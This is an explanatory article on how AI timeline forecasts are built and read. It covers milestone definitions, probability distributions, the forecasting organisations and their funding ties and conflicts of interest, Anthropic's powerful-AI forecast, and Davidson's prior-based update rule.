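# Sources of AI timeline forecasts: priors, long-form models, measured trends and expert judgement

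## What a timeline forecast states and how to read one

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or influence on the world. People have published such forecasts for decades. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) recounts that the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive by 2010, and in 1999 moved the date to 2040. Newer forecasts usually spread their probability over many years, and some forecasters revise theirs every few months. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, had its own staff write long reports on AI timelines to inform its work on the risks of advanced AI.

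A complete forecast has four parts, all of which a reader needs to interpret it: a milestone, a probability distribution over dates, the conditions that the forecaster assumes, and the evidence. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) has all four. It was written for the AI Futures Project, a group that builds forecasting models and scenarios. Its main milestone was an AI that can take over AI research from people. The forecasters thought this AI was likely to arrive during 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development by much. They gave the most weight to a report by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, on how fast the AI company Anthropic was progressing.

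### Milestones, from easier to harder

People who talk about AI timelines are often predicting the dates of different events. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists half a dozen, among them the creation of a system with a particular ability, its impact on the physical world, and the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. These could be years apart. Most published forecasts predict when AI will reach particular abilities, and the AI Futures Project has defined its milestones more carefully than most.

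The easiest of these milestones is the Automated Coder (AC). In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) define it as the point when a company trying to build advanced AI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The choice is hypothetical, so the milestone can be reached without any layoffs.

A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) also decides which experiments to run, a choice people may still make with an AC. Lifland and colleagues set the threshold for a SAR at roughly the point where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Beyond an AC's abilities, a SAR needs what they call research taste, meaning skill at setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results.

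Artificial general intelligence (AGI) requires abilities beyond AI research. *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, defines it as one or more computer programs that can do practically every kind of mental work as well as any person, at no greater cost than that person's labour. The forecasting platform Metaculus instead uses a four-part definition that includes robotic skills. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by 80,000 Hours, considers that definition too strict, because an AI that could do most remote jobs could still fail the robotics part, but also too loose, because an AI could meet all four parts and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

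Because of this looseness, the AI Futures Project mostly avoids the term and forecasts Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its proposed test is whether the system could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States if a large technology company were given it today and had three months to prepare. In *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D*, Greenblatt also requires the system to be at least twice as fast as the experts and within a factor of five of their cost. Greenblatt thinks SAR is probably a lower capability level than TED-AI, since an AI could automate AI research while still lagging people at something like vision. Some writers use AGI to mean TED-AI, as the AI Futures Project does in some of its charts.

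The last term, transformative AI, is defined by its effects, so it does not really belong on the same scale as the others. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote a 2020 report on it at Open Philanthropy, described it in the AXRP podcast episode *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) as software with as much impact on the world as the industrial or agricultural revolution. Cotra needed a more measurable definition for the report and chose AI capable of making economic growth ten times faster, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on forecasting transformative artificial intelligence*. Growth sped up by roughly that much in the Industrial Revolution, from about 0.1% a year to about 1%. An AI that outperforms every expert could stay in a laboratory for some time before it affected economic growth, and a set of narrower systems might affect growth earlier.

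A milestone's definition can also change while its name stays the same. In its 2025 work on the scenario *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project required a SAR to match a company's best researchers if they were 30 times faster and 30 times more numerous. Since December 2025, a SAR only has to match the best researchers as they are. The project's earlier coding milestone, the superhuman coder, was defined with a similar multiplier, so it is somewhat harder to reach than AC. A reader comparing a forecast made in 2025 with one made in 2026 therefore has to check that both use the same definition.

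Takeoff is the time between an earlier milestone and a much later one. The later milestone is often superintelligence. By the AI Futures Project's definition, a superintelligent AI's lead over the best people, in nearly every kind of mental work, is twice as large as their own lead over a typical professional. A takeoff forecast gives a duration, so it can stay the same when the dates of both milestones change. In December 2025 Eli Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow AC within one year and a 60% chance that it would follow within three.

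People disagree about how closely the milestones are linked. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR's report on Anthropic is evidence only about the automation of AI research. People who expect a long wait for TED-AI usually argue that other factors will delay it, such as collecting data in fields outside AI research, and a speedup at Anthropic is not evidence against that. The objection seems right as far as it goes. Evidence for an early SAR supports an early TED-AI only with a further argument about takeoff.

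### Probabilities, medians and modes

Forecasters are rarely certain of one date. They spread 100% of their probability over the future, and readers see one or two numbers from that distribution. The following distribution is an invented example for a forecaster writing at the start of 2026.

| Period | Chance that the milestone arrives in this period | Chance that it has arrived by the end of the period |
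|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 6% | 6% |
| 2027 | 15% | 21% |
| 2028 | 12% | 33% |
| 2029 | 10% | 43% |
| 2030 | 7% | 50% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% | 70% |
| 2036–2050 | 17% | 87% |
| After 2050, or never | 13% | |

The mode, or single most likely year, is 2027. The median is the end of 2030, which means the forecaster gives a 50% chance that the milestone will be reached by then. Both are consistent with the forecaster's 79% chance that it will not be reached by the end of 2027. Because of that 79%, seeing no sign of the milestone at the start of 2028 would not refute the forecast or even surprise the forecaster much.

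The mode and median differ because the distribution is right-skewed. The milestone cannot arrive in the past, so the distribution has a hard edge on the left, but it has no limit on the right. A missing idea or a shortage of data could delay the milestone by decades, and some people assign a small probability to "never". Any probability on "never" makes the average date infinite, which is one good reason to report medians.

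Real forecasts can be more lopsided than the invented one. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August 2026, gives a separate forecast for AC from each of the three. Lifland gave a 10% chance by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070. Less than three years separate his 10% and 50% dates, while more than forty separate his 50% and 90% dates. For the same probabilities, Halstead gave January 2027, January 2029 and January 2050, and Kokotajlo gave January 2027, November 2027 and April 2030. The three forecasts differ by five months at the 10% mark, about two years at the median and forty years at the 90% mark. The forecasters disagree mostly about how long AC could take if it does not come soon, and a reader who sees only the medians would miss this.

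The best-known confusion of mode and median concerns the title of *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). In November 2025 they added a note clarifying that 2027 had been their modal year for AGI at publication and that their medians were somewhat later.

A median forecast also moves later as time passes without the milestone. If 2026 and 2027 go by without it and the hypothetical forecaster learns nothing else, the forecaster drops the 21% assigned to those years and scales the remaining 79% up to 100%. The new median is the midpoint of that 79%, in about 2033. This is some three years later than before, although the forecaster's view of the problem hasn't changed. A revision of that size may therefore reflect only the passage of time, so it helps to compare a new forecast with what the old one would already imply by that date.

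Some forecasters fix the year and report the probability. Davidson gave a central estimate of 8% for AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100, so the median year is after 2100, if the probability ever reaches 50%. In principle, fixing the year and fixing the probability convey the same information, but in surveys the choice between them, like other details of wording, changes the answers considerably.

### What the forecast assumes

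A forecast can state the probability that something will happen, or the probability that it will happen if some condition holds. For AI, the most important condition is that nobody deliberately slows development. For example, a forecaster might give a 50% chance of reaching the milestone by the end of 2030 without a deliberate slowdown, but also think there is a 40% chance that governments or companies impose a serious one, which would cut the chance to 10%. The overall probability is then 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10%, or 34%. Both the 50% and the 34% accurately represent the forecaster's view, so somebody deciding how quickly to prepare a regulation needs to know which one the forecast reports.

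Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project was unclear about whether its dates allowed for non-technical delays. Its supplementary documents implied that they did, while some of its forecasters explicitly assumed there would be no such delays. The project then clarified that its dates are conditional on things going as fast as is technically feasible. A real pause would make such a forecast impossible to score, because its condition would not have been met.

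The same group's scenario *AI 2040* shows how far apart the two kinds of date can be. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments act together and superintelligence arrives in 2040; without their intervention, it would have arrived in 2030. The AI Futures Project calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction, so 2040 is not the group's forecast.

### What the forecast rests on

Forecasters often distinguish an outside view from an inside view. The outside view starts from a class of similar past cases and asks how they usually went. Davidson illustrates it with a person who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since learned only the yearly totals of researchers and computation and that AGI does not exist yet. The probability this person should assign to AGI is a prior, which is a probability held before looking at the specific evidence. The inside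 view looks at the details of the case: what an AGI would require, how much of that exists, and when the rest will follow. The outside view ignores nearly everything known about today's systems, while the inside view is only as good as its account of how they improve. Both require judgement. For example, Davidson had to choose which past technologies resemble AGI, and plausible choices moved his 8% estimate to anywhere from 1% to 18%.

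Many inside views are based on a single quantity, training computation. A developer trains an AI model by having computers adjust its internal numbers until it performs well, and forecasters measure that work in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Kokotajlo and colleagues put the language model GPT-3 at 3 × 10²³ FLOP and its successor GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵, about 67 times as many. According to the summary in Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, Cotra's report treats computation as the main bottleneck and so estimates when developers will be able to afford enough FLOP. The report's median date for transformative AI was 2050.

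Effective compute adjusts a raw FLOP count for improvements in methods. If a new technique reaches the same ability with half the operations, each FLOP counts as two old ones. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) writes effective compute as C × S, where C is training computation and S is a multiplier for the efficiency of the algorithms. A developer who uses ten times the computation and methods three times as efficient has 30 times the effective compute. Estimating S requires a measure of ability, and different tests may give different values. The AI Futures Project now also doubts that one number for training computation can still determine how capable a model is. Since August 2026 its website has by default shown the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI derives from many tests.

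A published date may also include the forecaster's own adjustment to a model's result. In December 2025, Lifland's version of the AI Futures Model gave a median of late 2030 for AC, but Lifland's own median was mid-2032. Lifland added the extra time mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data. Forecasters call this adjusted estimate their all-things-considered view.

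Published forecasts draw on five main kinds of evidence. The examples below date different milestones, so their years do not contradict one another.

| Kind of evidence | What the forecaster extrapolates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Priors from the history of technology | How often comparable research efforts have succeeded | Davidson, 2021: 8% chance of AGI by 2036 |
| Computing power required | Growth in affordable computation, up to an estimate of what human-level AI needs | Cotra, 2020: median of 2050 for transformative AI |
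| Measured trends | A measurement of AI ability or usefulness, up to a chosen threshold | Lifland and colleagues, August 2026: AC in May 2028, if the speed-up that AI gives programmers keeps growing at its estimated rate |
| Models in which AI speeds up AI research | Computation, human labour and the share of research that AI automates, each affecting the others | METR, 2026: AI automates 99% of AI research in about 2032 |
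| Surveys, panels and platforms | Nothing directly; the organiser combines many people's judgements | AI researchers surveyed in 2023, in the review by 80,000 Hours: 50% chance by 2047 of AI that does every task better or more cheaply than people |

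## The organisations that publish forecasts, and how far they depend on one another

About a dozen organisations produce most of the timeline forecasts that other people quote. They range from a grant-maker that gives away a billion dollars a year to teams of three or four people, and many of the people in them know one another.

### Who makes the forecasts

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). In November 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving and said it had given over $4 billion on behalf of Tuna and Moskovitz (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports more than $1 billion in giving in 2025. Forecasting was a small part of its work, alongside the AI safety research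 it had funded since 2015. It released Cotra's report as a draft for public comment. A funder that plans around its own forecasts has good reason to want them to be accurate, but it also tends to hire people who already take the subject seriously.

According to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*, Epoch AI started in 2021 as volunteers collecting data on AI models, and became an organisation after their 2022 paper on training computation. It keeps databases of models, chips and data centres, tests new models, and builds its own forecasting models. Its researchers do not all hold the same view. The reports listed in its *The future of AI* include one from April 2026 that found AI capabilities accelerating on three of four measures, and one from July 2026 that gave a reason progress might stay slow even once AI can do all the research.

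METR mostly measures AI systems and leaves the forecasting to others. Its founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI (LawZero, *Beth Barnes*). METR began inside another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and separated from it in December 2023. METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees, according to Gyges (2026), *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* Its best-known measurement is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete with a given reliability. METR's *Why donate?* accurately describes this research as "central to forecasts of when AI will have transformative impacts".

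The AI Futures Project is smaller still. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland recalls that he, Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen worked full-time on the scenario. Romeo Dean worked on it part-time, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. Between December 2025 and August 2026, the project published a new model, two updates to its timelines, a post correcting misunderstandings and a grading of its own predictions for 2025.

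Other nonprofits have narrower specialities:

- AI Impacts, which Katja Grace leads, surveys AI researchers.
- The Forecasting Research Institute, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped to found in 2022, runs forecasting panels and studies how well they work.
- Forethought, where Davidson now works, studies what would happen once AI could do AI research.
- The Median Group, a small team active in the late 2010s, tried to estimate what share of the insights needed for AGI researchers had already found.

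Metaculus, founded in 2015, is a website that combines forecasts from anyone who enters one. Its main AGI question had 314 forecasters in October 2022 and nearly 2,000 responses by early 2026, according to 80,000 Hours. Samotsvety is a team of forecasters with strong records on Metaculus and in forecasting contests, and eight of its members contributed to its 2023 AGI forecast. Their record is the main reason to trust them, but they earned it on questions that resolve within a few years.

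Very little of this work goes through a journal before people use it. Most review comes from colleagues who comment on drafts and strangers who comment after publication, which is quick and sometimes effective. For example, a reader noticed that Epoch AI had treated one forecaster's "more than 10%" as exactly 10%, and Epoch AI redid the calculation. METR also published a correction of a modelling error in its time-horizon work, which its *Progress Report* (2026) lists. However, the colleagues who comment on drafts mostly come from the organisations described here, which weakens the review.

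### Epoch AI's 2023 review

In January 2023 Epoch AI published a review of ten forecasts, five based on explicit models and five on people's judgement. Eight of its staff rated how much they trusted each one. They estimated how likely each model's assumptions and method were to be essentially accurate, and how likely each person or group was to be well calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Epoch AI then scaled the ratings so that each set of five added up to 1.

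| Forecast | Kind | Median date | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's 2020 report | Inside-view model | 2052 | 0.50 |
| Davidson's priors | Outside-view model | After 2100 | 0.28 |
| Past jumps in the rate of economic growth | Outside-view model | After 2100 | 0.16 |
| Median Group's count of insights | Outside-view model | After 3000 | 0.03 |
| Simulating a whole human brain | Inside-view model | 2064 | 0.03 |
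| Samotsvety | Judgement | 2043 | 0.40 |
| Metaculus | Judgement | 2039 | 0.23 |
| Cotra's personal forecast, 2022 | Judgement | 2040 | 0.17 |
| Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy | Judgement | 2060 | 0.12 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | Judgement | 2059 | 0.08 |

The inside-view models gave earlier dates than the outside-view models, and the judgement forecasts were mostly closer to the inside-view models. Epoch AI attributes the gap to the outside-view models' long tails, which put a lot of probability on dates centuries away. These dates most likely represent futures where AGI needs several breakthroughs that nobody has yet foreseen. Inside-view models extrapolate inputs that people already understand, such as computation, so they allow less for such breakthroughs.

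This pattern comes from five models. Only two of them are inside-view, and Epoch AI's staff gave one of those almost no weight. The ten forecasts also did not all predict the same milestone. Epoch AI left out forecasts that came with little explanation, such as Kokotajlo's, so the review is not a fair sample of opinion at the time. Individual staff members gave Cotra's report weights ranging from 0.14 to 0.83. The combined median was 2089 for the models and 2045 for the judgements, and Epoch AI warned that the 2089 figure depended heavily on the weights and even more on the method of averaging.

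Four of the ten forecasts are by Cotra, Davidson and Karnofsky, who all worked at Open Philanthropy. The two models from Open Philanthropy received 78% of the weight given to models. Cotra's personal forecast used the same model as her report with updated inputs, and Karnofsky's drew on several of the models in the table. Epoch AI thanked Misha Yagudin, a co-founder of Samotsvety, and Zach Stein-Perlman, then at AI Impacts, for comments on a review that rated both groups' forecasts.

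### How many independent forecasts there are

Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more since 2022. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave about $47.8 million of the roughly $50.1 million for which the list states an amount, or 96%. Epoch AI also earns money from contracts. The first of Coefficient Giving's grants, for $1.96 million, came in June 2022, seven months before Epoch AI's staff rated two Open Philanthropy reports as the best models available. Nothing suggests that the grant bought the ratings, and staff following a funder's wishes would probably have disagreed less, but the ratings are still not an outside endorsement.

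Open Philanthropy also made grants to AI Impacts, the Forecasting Research Institute and Metaculus. METR does not name Coefficient Giving among its donors, but two of Epoch AI's other funders, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, also support METR. Gyges traces a further $10 million of METR's funding to a programme at the RAND Corporation that Coefficient Giving had paid for.

People also move between the organisations. Cotra left Coefficient Giving for METR, according to METR's *Ajeya Cotra*. Jean-Stanislas Denain co-wrote Epoch AI's April 2026 report on acceleration and is now on METR's list of technical staff. Lifland helped to lead Samotsvety before working on *AI 2027*, so anyone who counts both as expert opinion is partly counting Lifland twice. Ryan Greenblatt may have the most connections. Forethought's *Ryan Greenblatt* describes Greenblatt as a Forethought board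 member and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR lists Greenblatt as technical staff, and Greenblatt co-wrote *AI 2040* with the AI Futures Project.

Shared data probably matters more than shared staff. The AI Futures Model relies on METR's time horizons. A METR researcher then published a simplified version of that model, and METR's estimate that AI will do 99% of AI research in about 2032 comes from the simplified version. Although the two forecasts come from different organisations, the second is a variant of the first and both depend on METR's tasks. A longer chain starts with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI built. Anthropic made its own version, METR used that version in assessing Anthropic's progress, and the AI Futures Project gave METR's assessment more weight than any other evidence in its November 2026 update.

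Agreement among forecasters who share data and assumptions is weaker evidence than agreement among independent ones. Suppose ten people forecast the date of the same event, each with a typical error of ten years. If their errors are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the average forecast has a typical error of about 3.2 years. Shared data and assumptions tend to push the errors in the same direction, so they cancel less. When every pair of forecasts has errors with correlation ρ, n forecasts are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten forecasts are equivalent to 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8, independent ones, and their average has a typical error of 7.4 years. Even a hundred such forecasts would be equivalent to slightly fewer than two independent ones. The 0.5 is only an illustration, because nobody has measured ρ for AI timelines.

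There are two reasons not to dismiss all these organisations as an echo chamber. First, they often disagree. The three forecasters at the AI Futures Project work from much the same evidence, yet their 90% dates differ by forty years. Second, the most independent forecasters tend to know the least about AI, because anyone who learns enough to have a useful opinion will usually have read Epoch AI and METR. The superforecasters in a 2022 tournament had little stake in the field, but 80,000 Hours points out that they lacked expertise in it and made predictions about training computation that soon proved wrong. Samotsvety's members knew more about AI and gave much earlier dates, though 80,000 Hours suspects that the team attracts people who already think AI is important.

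### Conflicts of interest

Conflicts of interest are a separate problem from dependence, because ten forecasters could be independent of one another and still all have a reason to prefer early dates.

The best-known case concerns FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that OpenAI paid for and Epoch AI released in November 2024. Epoch AI disclosed the funding only in December, when OpenAI announced a high score on the test for its o3 model, and some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about it. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open. It said that OpenAI had agreed orally not to train on the material, and that it would withhold a separate set of problems from OpenAI as a check. This matters for timelines because FrontierMath scores feed into the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a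 company that trained on the problems would distort the index too.

Epoch AI now publishes a list of its larger contracts, with clients including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Anthropic and METR. It promises to disclose sponsorship and data-access agreements with industry, and considers whether it will have full editorial independence before it takes on a partner. It also invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, reasoning that these would gain value in the futures where its work matters most, though a critic could reasonably reply that this makes Epoch AI richer if AI succeeds.

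In April 2025 three Epoch AI researchers, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, founded Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI systems with the aim of automating all work. People who had supported Epoch AI as a safety-minded project objected that it had trained the founders of a business that would speed AI up. Epoch AI says that it is neutral on whether AI progress is good, that its staff are divided on the question, and that some of its research may advance the technology. The episode is weak evidence that its forecasts are biased. Erdil had argued publicly for timelines of several decades, and shorter ones would have been a more obvious pitch for a start-up selling automation.

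METR depends on the cooperation of the companies it assesses. It takes no money from AI companies, but it accepts large amounts of free use of their models. In an earlier appeal for donations, Barnes wrote that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and that it was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies. METR now refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. It also has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose in its reports any conflict it cannot remove.

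Since October 2026, a METR team has had access to Anthropic's internal systems similar to an employee's. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and that METR will publish its results. Anthropic can still require redactions. It removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), though METR was free to tell readers about the removal.

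Gyges thinks these safeguards are nowhere near enough. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared building that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties could not legally audit a client, that free model use is worth millions of dollars, and that Anthropic could end the arrangement at any time. Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, was once an unpaid adviser to METR. METR disclosed in *Holden Karnofsky* that he is married to Anthropic's president.

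The strongest of these points seems to be that access can be withdrawn, which gives METR a lasting reason to stay on good terms. The RAND money is much weaker evidence. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that it would reach METR, but concedes that this cannot be proved. METR has also criticised Anthropic in public. In May 2026 it found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and it published both the original and updated versions of its review (METR, 2026).

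OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, in November 2026. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but pointed out that they would get less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

AI companies have the clearest conflict of interest. Predicting that AGI will arrive soon helps a company raise money and recruit, and people who expect AGI soon are more likely to run such a company. 80,000 Hours still gives the companies' forecasts some weight, because their leaders see unreleased systems first and have recently been among the most accurate forecasters, though too optimistic. Unlike the nonprofits, the companies seldom explain how they reached their dates.

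### Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI

Anthropic has made the clearest forecast of any AI company. In March 2025 it told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written in an earlier essay that such an AI could work alone on tasks lasting weeks, and that its developer could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Jack Clark, a co-founder, confirmed in September 2025 that Anthropic still held roughly this view.

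Anthropic's forecast has no probability, no test for when AI has become powerful enough, and no earlier milestones to show whether it is on course. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, Greenblatt tried to fill these gaps, reading "we expect" as a probability of about 50% and taking powerful AI to mean AI that could do nearly all of three kinds of work, namely AI research, the remote part of research at most companies in most scientific fields, and remote white-collar jobs. By this standard, the forecast was wrong if AI obviously cannot do any of these by the start of July 2027.

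Greenblatt then worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027 to set out what should happen before then if progress is fairly smooth. Anthropic has not endorsed this schedule.

| Date | What the forecast would imply |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | AI makes research engineers 1.8 times as fast, and usually succeeds at tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Engineers are almost 3 times as fast, and AI usually succeeds at two-week tasks |
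| September 2026 | Engineers are about 5 times as fast, and AI usually succeeds at tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | AI can do virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | AI can do virtually all AI research |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI |

These milestones are better than the share of code that AI writes, which Amodei used in earlier predictions. Greenblatt noted that AI probably already wrote most of the code that Anthropic's staff committed in late 2025, but employees reported that it made them only 20% to 40% faster.

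Greenblatt put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%, mainly because it would require progress far above the trend in METR's time horizons. That estimate, now a year old, shows how hard it is to find an independent check. Greenblatt made a schedule by compressing the one in *AI 2027* to 60% of its length, estimated past task lengths by halving METR's time horizons, and thanked Cotra, Kokotajlo, Lifland and METR's Megan Kinniment for comments or discussion.

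When the deadline passes, Anthropic's employees will be the first to know whether AI can do virtually all of the company's research. If the most capable systems remain unreleased, outsiders may have to wait to find out.

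## Forecasts from priors over technological development

Forecasters who work from priors consider how long people have usually taken to reach comparable goals, and how far the failures to date should lower expectations. They need hardly any knowledge of AI and no access to an AI company. Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy is the fullest treatment of this approach. It concentrates on the end of 2036 because Karnofsky had written in 2016 that transformative AI had a better than 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, and Davidson wanted a number that readers could compare with that one.

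### Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen on each of the past N days. He treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and assumed that before the first day every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After N sunrises in a row, the chance of another is then (N + 1) / (N + 2). This is the fraction of days with a sunrise if two imaginary days are added to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

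For AGI, each year is a trial and every trial so far has failed. Davidson starts the count in 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field, and so has 64 failures by the end of 2020. Adding the two imaginary years, one of them a success, gives a chance of 1/66 for 2021. If 2021 fails too, the chance for 2022 is 1/67, and so on. The chance that all sixteen years up to 2036 fail is

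65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81,

because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. That leaves 16/81, or about 20%, for AGI by 2036.

Davidson rejects this figure because the same rule, applied in 1956, gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. Anyone who knew how ambitious research projects usually go would have thought those odds far too high. The rule's estimate has since fallen a long way, but only because of 64 years of failure. It makes no allowance for AGI having looked hard from the start.

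The answer also depends on the length of a trial. With two-year trials, the chance for the first decade drops from 91% to 83%, and with monthly trials it rises to 99%, although nothing about AI research has changed. Davidson advises distrusting this kind of reasoning in general. For example, it suggests that a building that went up a month ago will stand for about another month.

### Davidson's update rule

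Davidson keeps the trials and replaces Laplace's starting belief with one that the forecaster can adjust. Two numbers describe it. The first-trial probability, f, is the chance that the very first trial succeeds. The number of virtual successes, v, determines how firmly the forecaster holds on to f as failures come in. After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

v / (v/f + n).

The forecaster starts with v imaginary successes in v/f imaginary trials, a success rate of f, and then adds the n real failures to the number of trials. Laplace's rule is the case where f is 1/2 and v is 1. The forecaster also has to choose what to count as a trial and the date from which to count failures, which Davidson calls the start of the regime.

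With f = 1/300, v = 1, a start in 1956 and calendar years as trials, the chance of AGI in the next year falls from 1/300 at the start to 1/(300 + 64), or 1/364, by the end of 2020. The chance that all sixteen years from 2021 to 2036 fail is 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379, which cancels to 363/379. The chance of AGI by 2036 is therefore 16/379, or 4.2%. Counting 1956 itself as a full year of failure gives 1 − 364/380, which is also 4.2%.

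When v is 1, a first-trial probability of 1/N means that AGI has an even chance of arriving within the first N − 1 trials. Someone who chose 1/300 in 1956 would have given AGI an even chance of arriving by 2255.

| f, per year | Years of research for an even chance | Chance within the first 100 years | Chance by 2036, given no AGI by 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 49 | 67% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 99 | 50% | 8.9% |
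| 1/300 | 299 | 25% | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 999 | 9% | 1.5% |
| 1/3000 | 2,999 | 3.2% | 0.5% |

These numbers undermine the common argument that AGI cannot be close because AI researchers have failed to build it for decades. In the worked example, 64 years of failure lower the yearly chance of success by less than a fifth. Failure is strong evidence only against an expectation of quick success. To reach a 1% chance of AGI by 2036 with this rule, a forecaster must have believed in 1956 that AGI would probably take more than a thousand years. That belief may be defensible, but it needs support other than the failures.

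### Where the first-trial probability comes from

The choice of f affects the result more than any other input. Davidson estimates f from four reference classes, meaning groups of past cases that resemble AGI in some respect.

| Reference class | What it suggests for f | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; cautiously 1/300, optimistically 1/50 | Most |
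| High-impact technologies that such fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or more strictly below 1/300 | Weakly |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

The first class gets most of the weight. Davidson's supplement on it, *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, lists successes. Nobody had managed controlled, powered flight before 1900, but people landed on the Moon in 1969. Physicists did not know about the strong nuclear force in 1930, but there was an atom bomb by 1945. The first commercial steam engine appeared in 1712, and by 1860 steam supplied 80% of power in the United States. According to the main report, there are 11 examples, with a median duration of 75 years. Taken at face value, such durations suggest an f between 1/100 and 1/50.

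Davidson then lowers this estimate for several reasons. AGI may be harder than anything on the list. It may consist of thousands of specialised systems, each needing its own development. Researchers may do better when they explore a new area than when they pursue a goal announced in advance. And everything on the list succeeded, because Davidson picked the examples with hindsight. For this last reason alone, Davidson divides the estimate by three. The result is 1/300, which implies a 25% chance of AGI in the first century of research. Davidson says this feels roughly right as a conservative view.

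So the most important number in the report comes from eleven successes and a correction for failures that nobody has counted. Davidson calls all four arguments fairly weak and says that a reasonable person could differ from his estimates by a factor of three in either direction. He proposes collecting the central goals of many scientific fields and seeing how often the fields achieved them. He also suggests testing the method on the technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important. Either study would improve the forecast more than any refinement of the mathematics.

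The second class is a check on the whole method. Davidson supposes that scientific fields were pursuing ten transformative technologies in 2020 and expects them to produce fewer than one every 20 years on average. If f were large for all ten, the rule would predict far more. The third class uses a common objection, that inventions with so much impact hardly ever happen, to set an upper limit on f. It contains at most two cases. The conjectures have the best data, which AI Impacts collected, but proving a theorem is not much like building a general-purpose machine. After considering all four classes, Davidson favours a range for f from 1/1000 to 1/100 and a central value of 1/300, "perhaps higher".

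The number of virtual successes, v, matters less. Suppose a forecaster starts at 1/100 and then sees 50 failures. With v = 0.1, the estimate falls to 1/600, which seems too large a drop, since 50 failures are not surprising at those odds. With v = 10, it falls only to 1/105, which seems too small a drop. With v = 1, it falls to 1/150. Davidson prefers values from 0.5 to 1, and when f is 1/300, varying v within that range only moves the 2036 figure between 3.6% and 4.2%.

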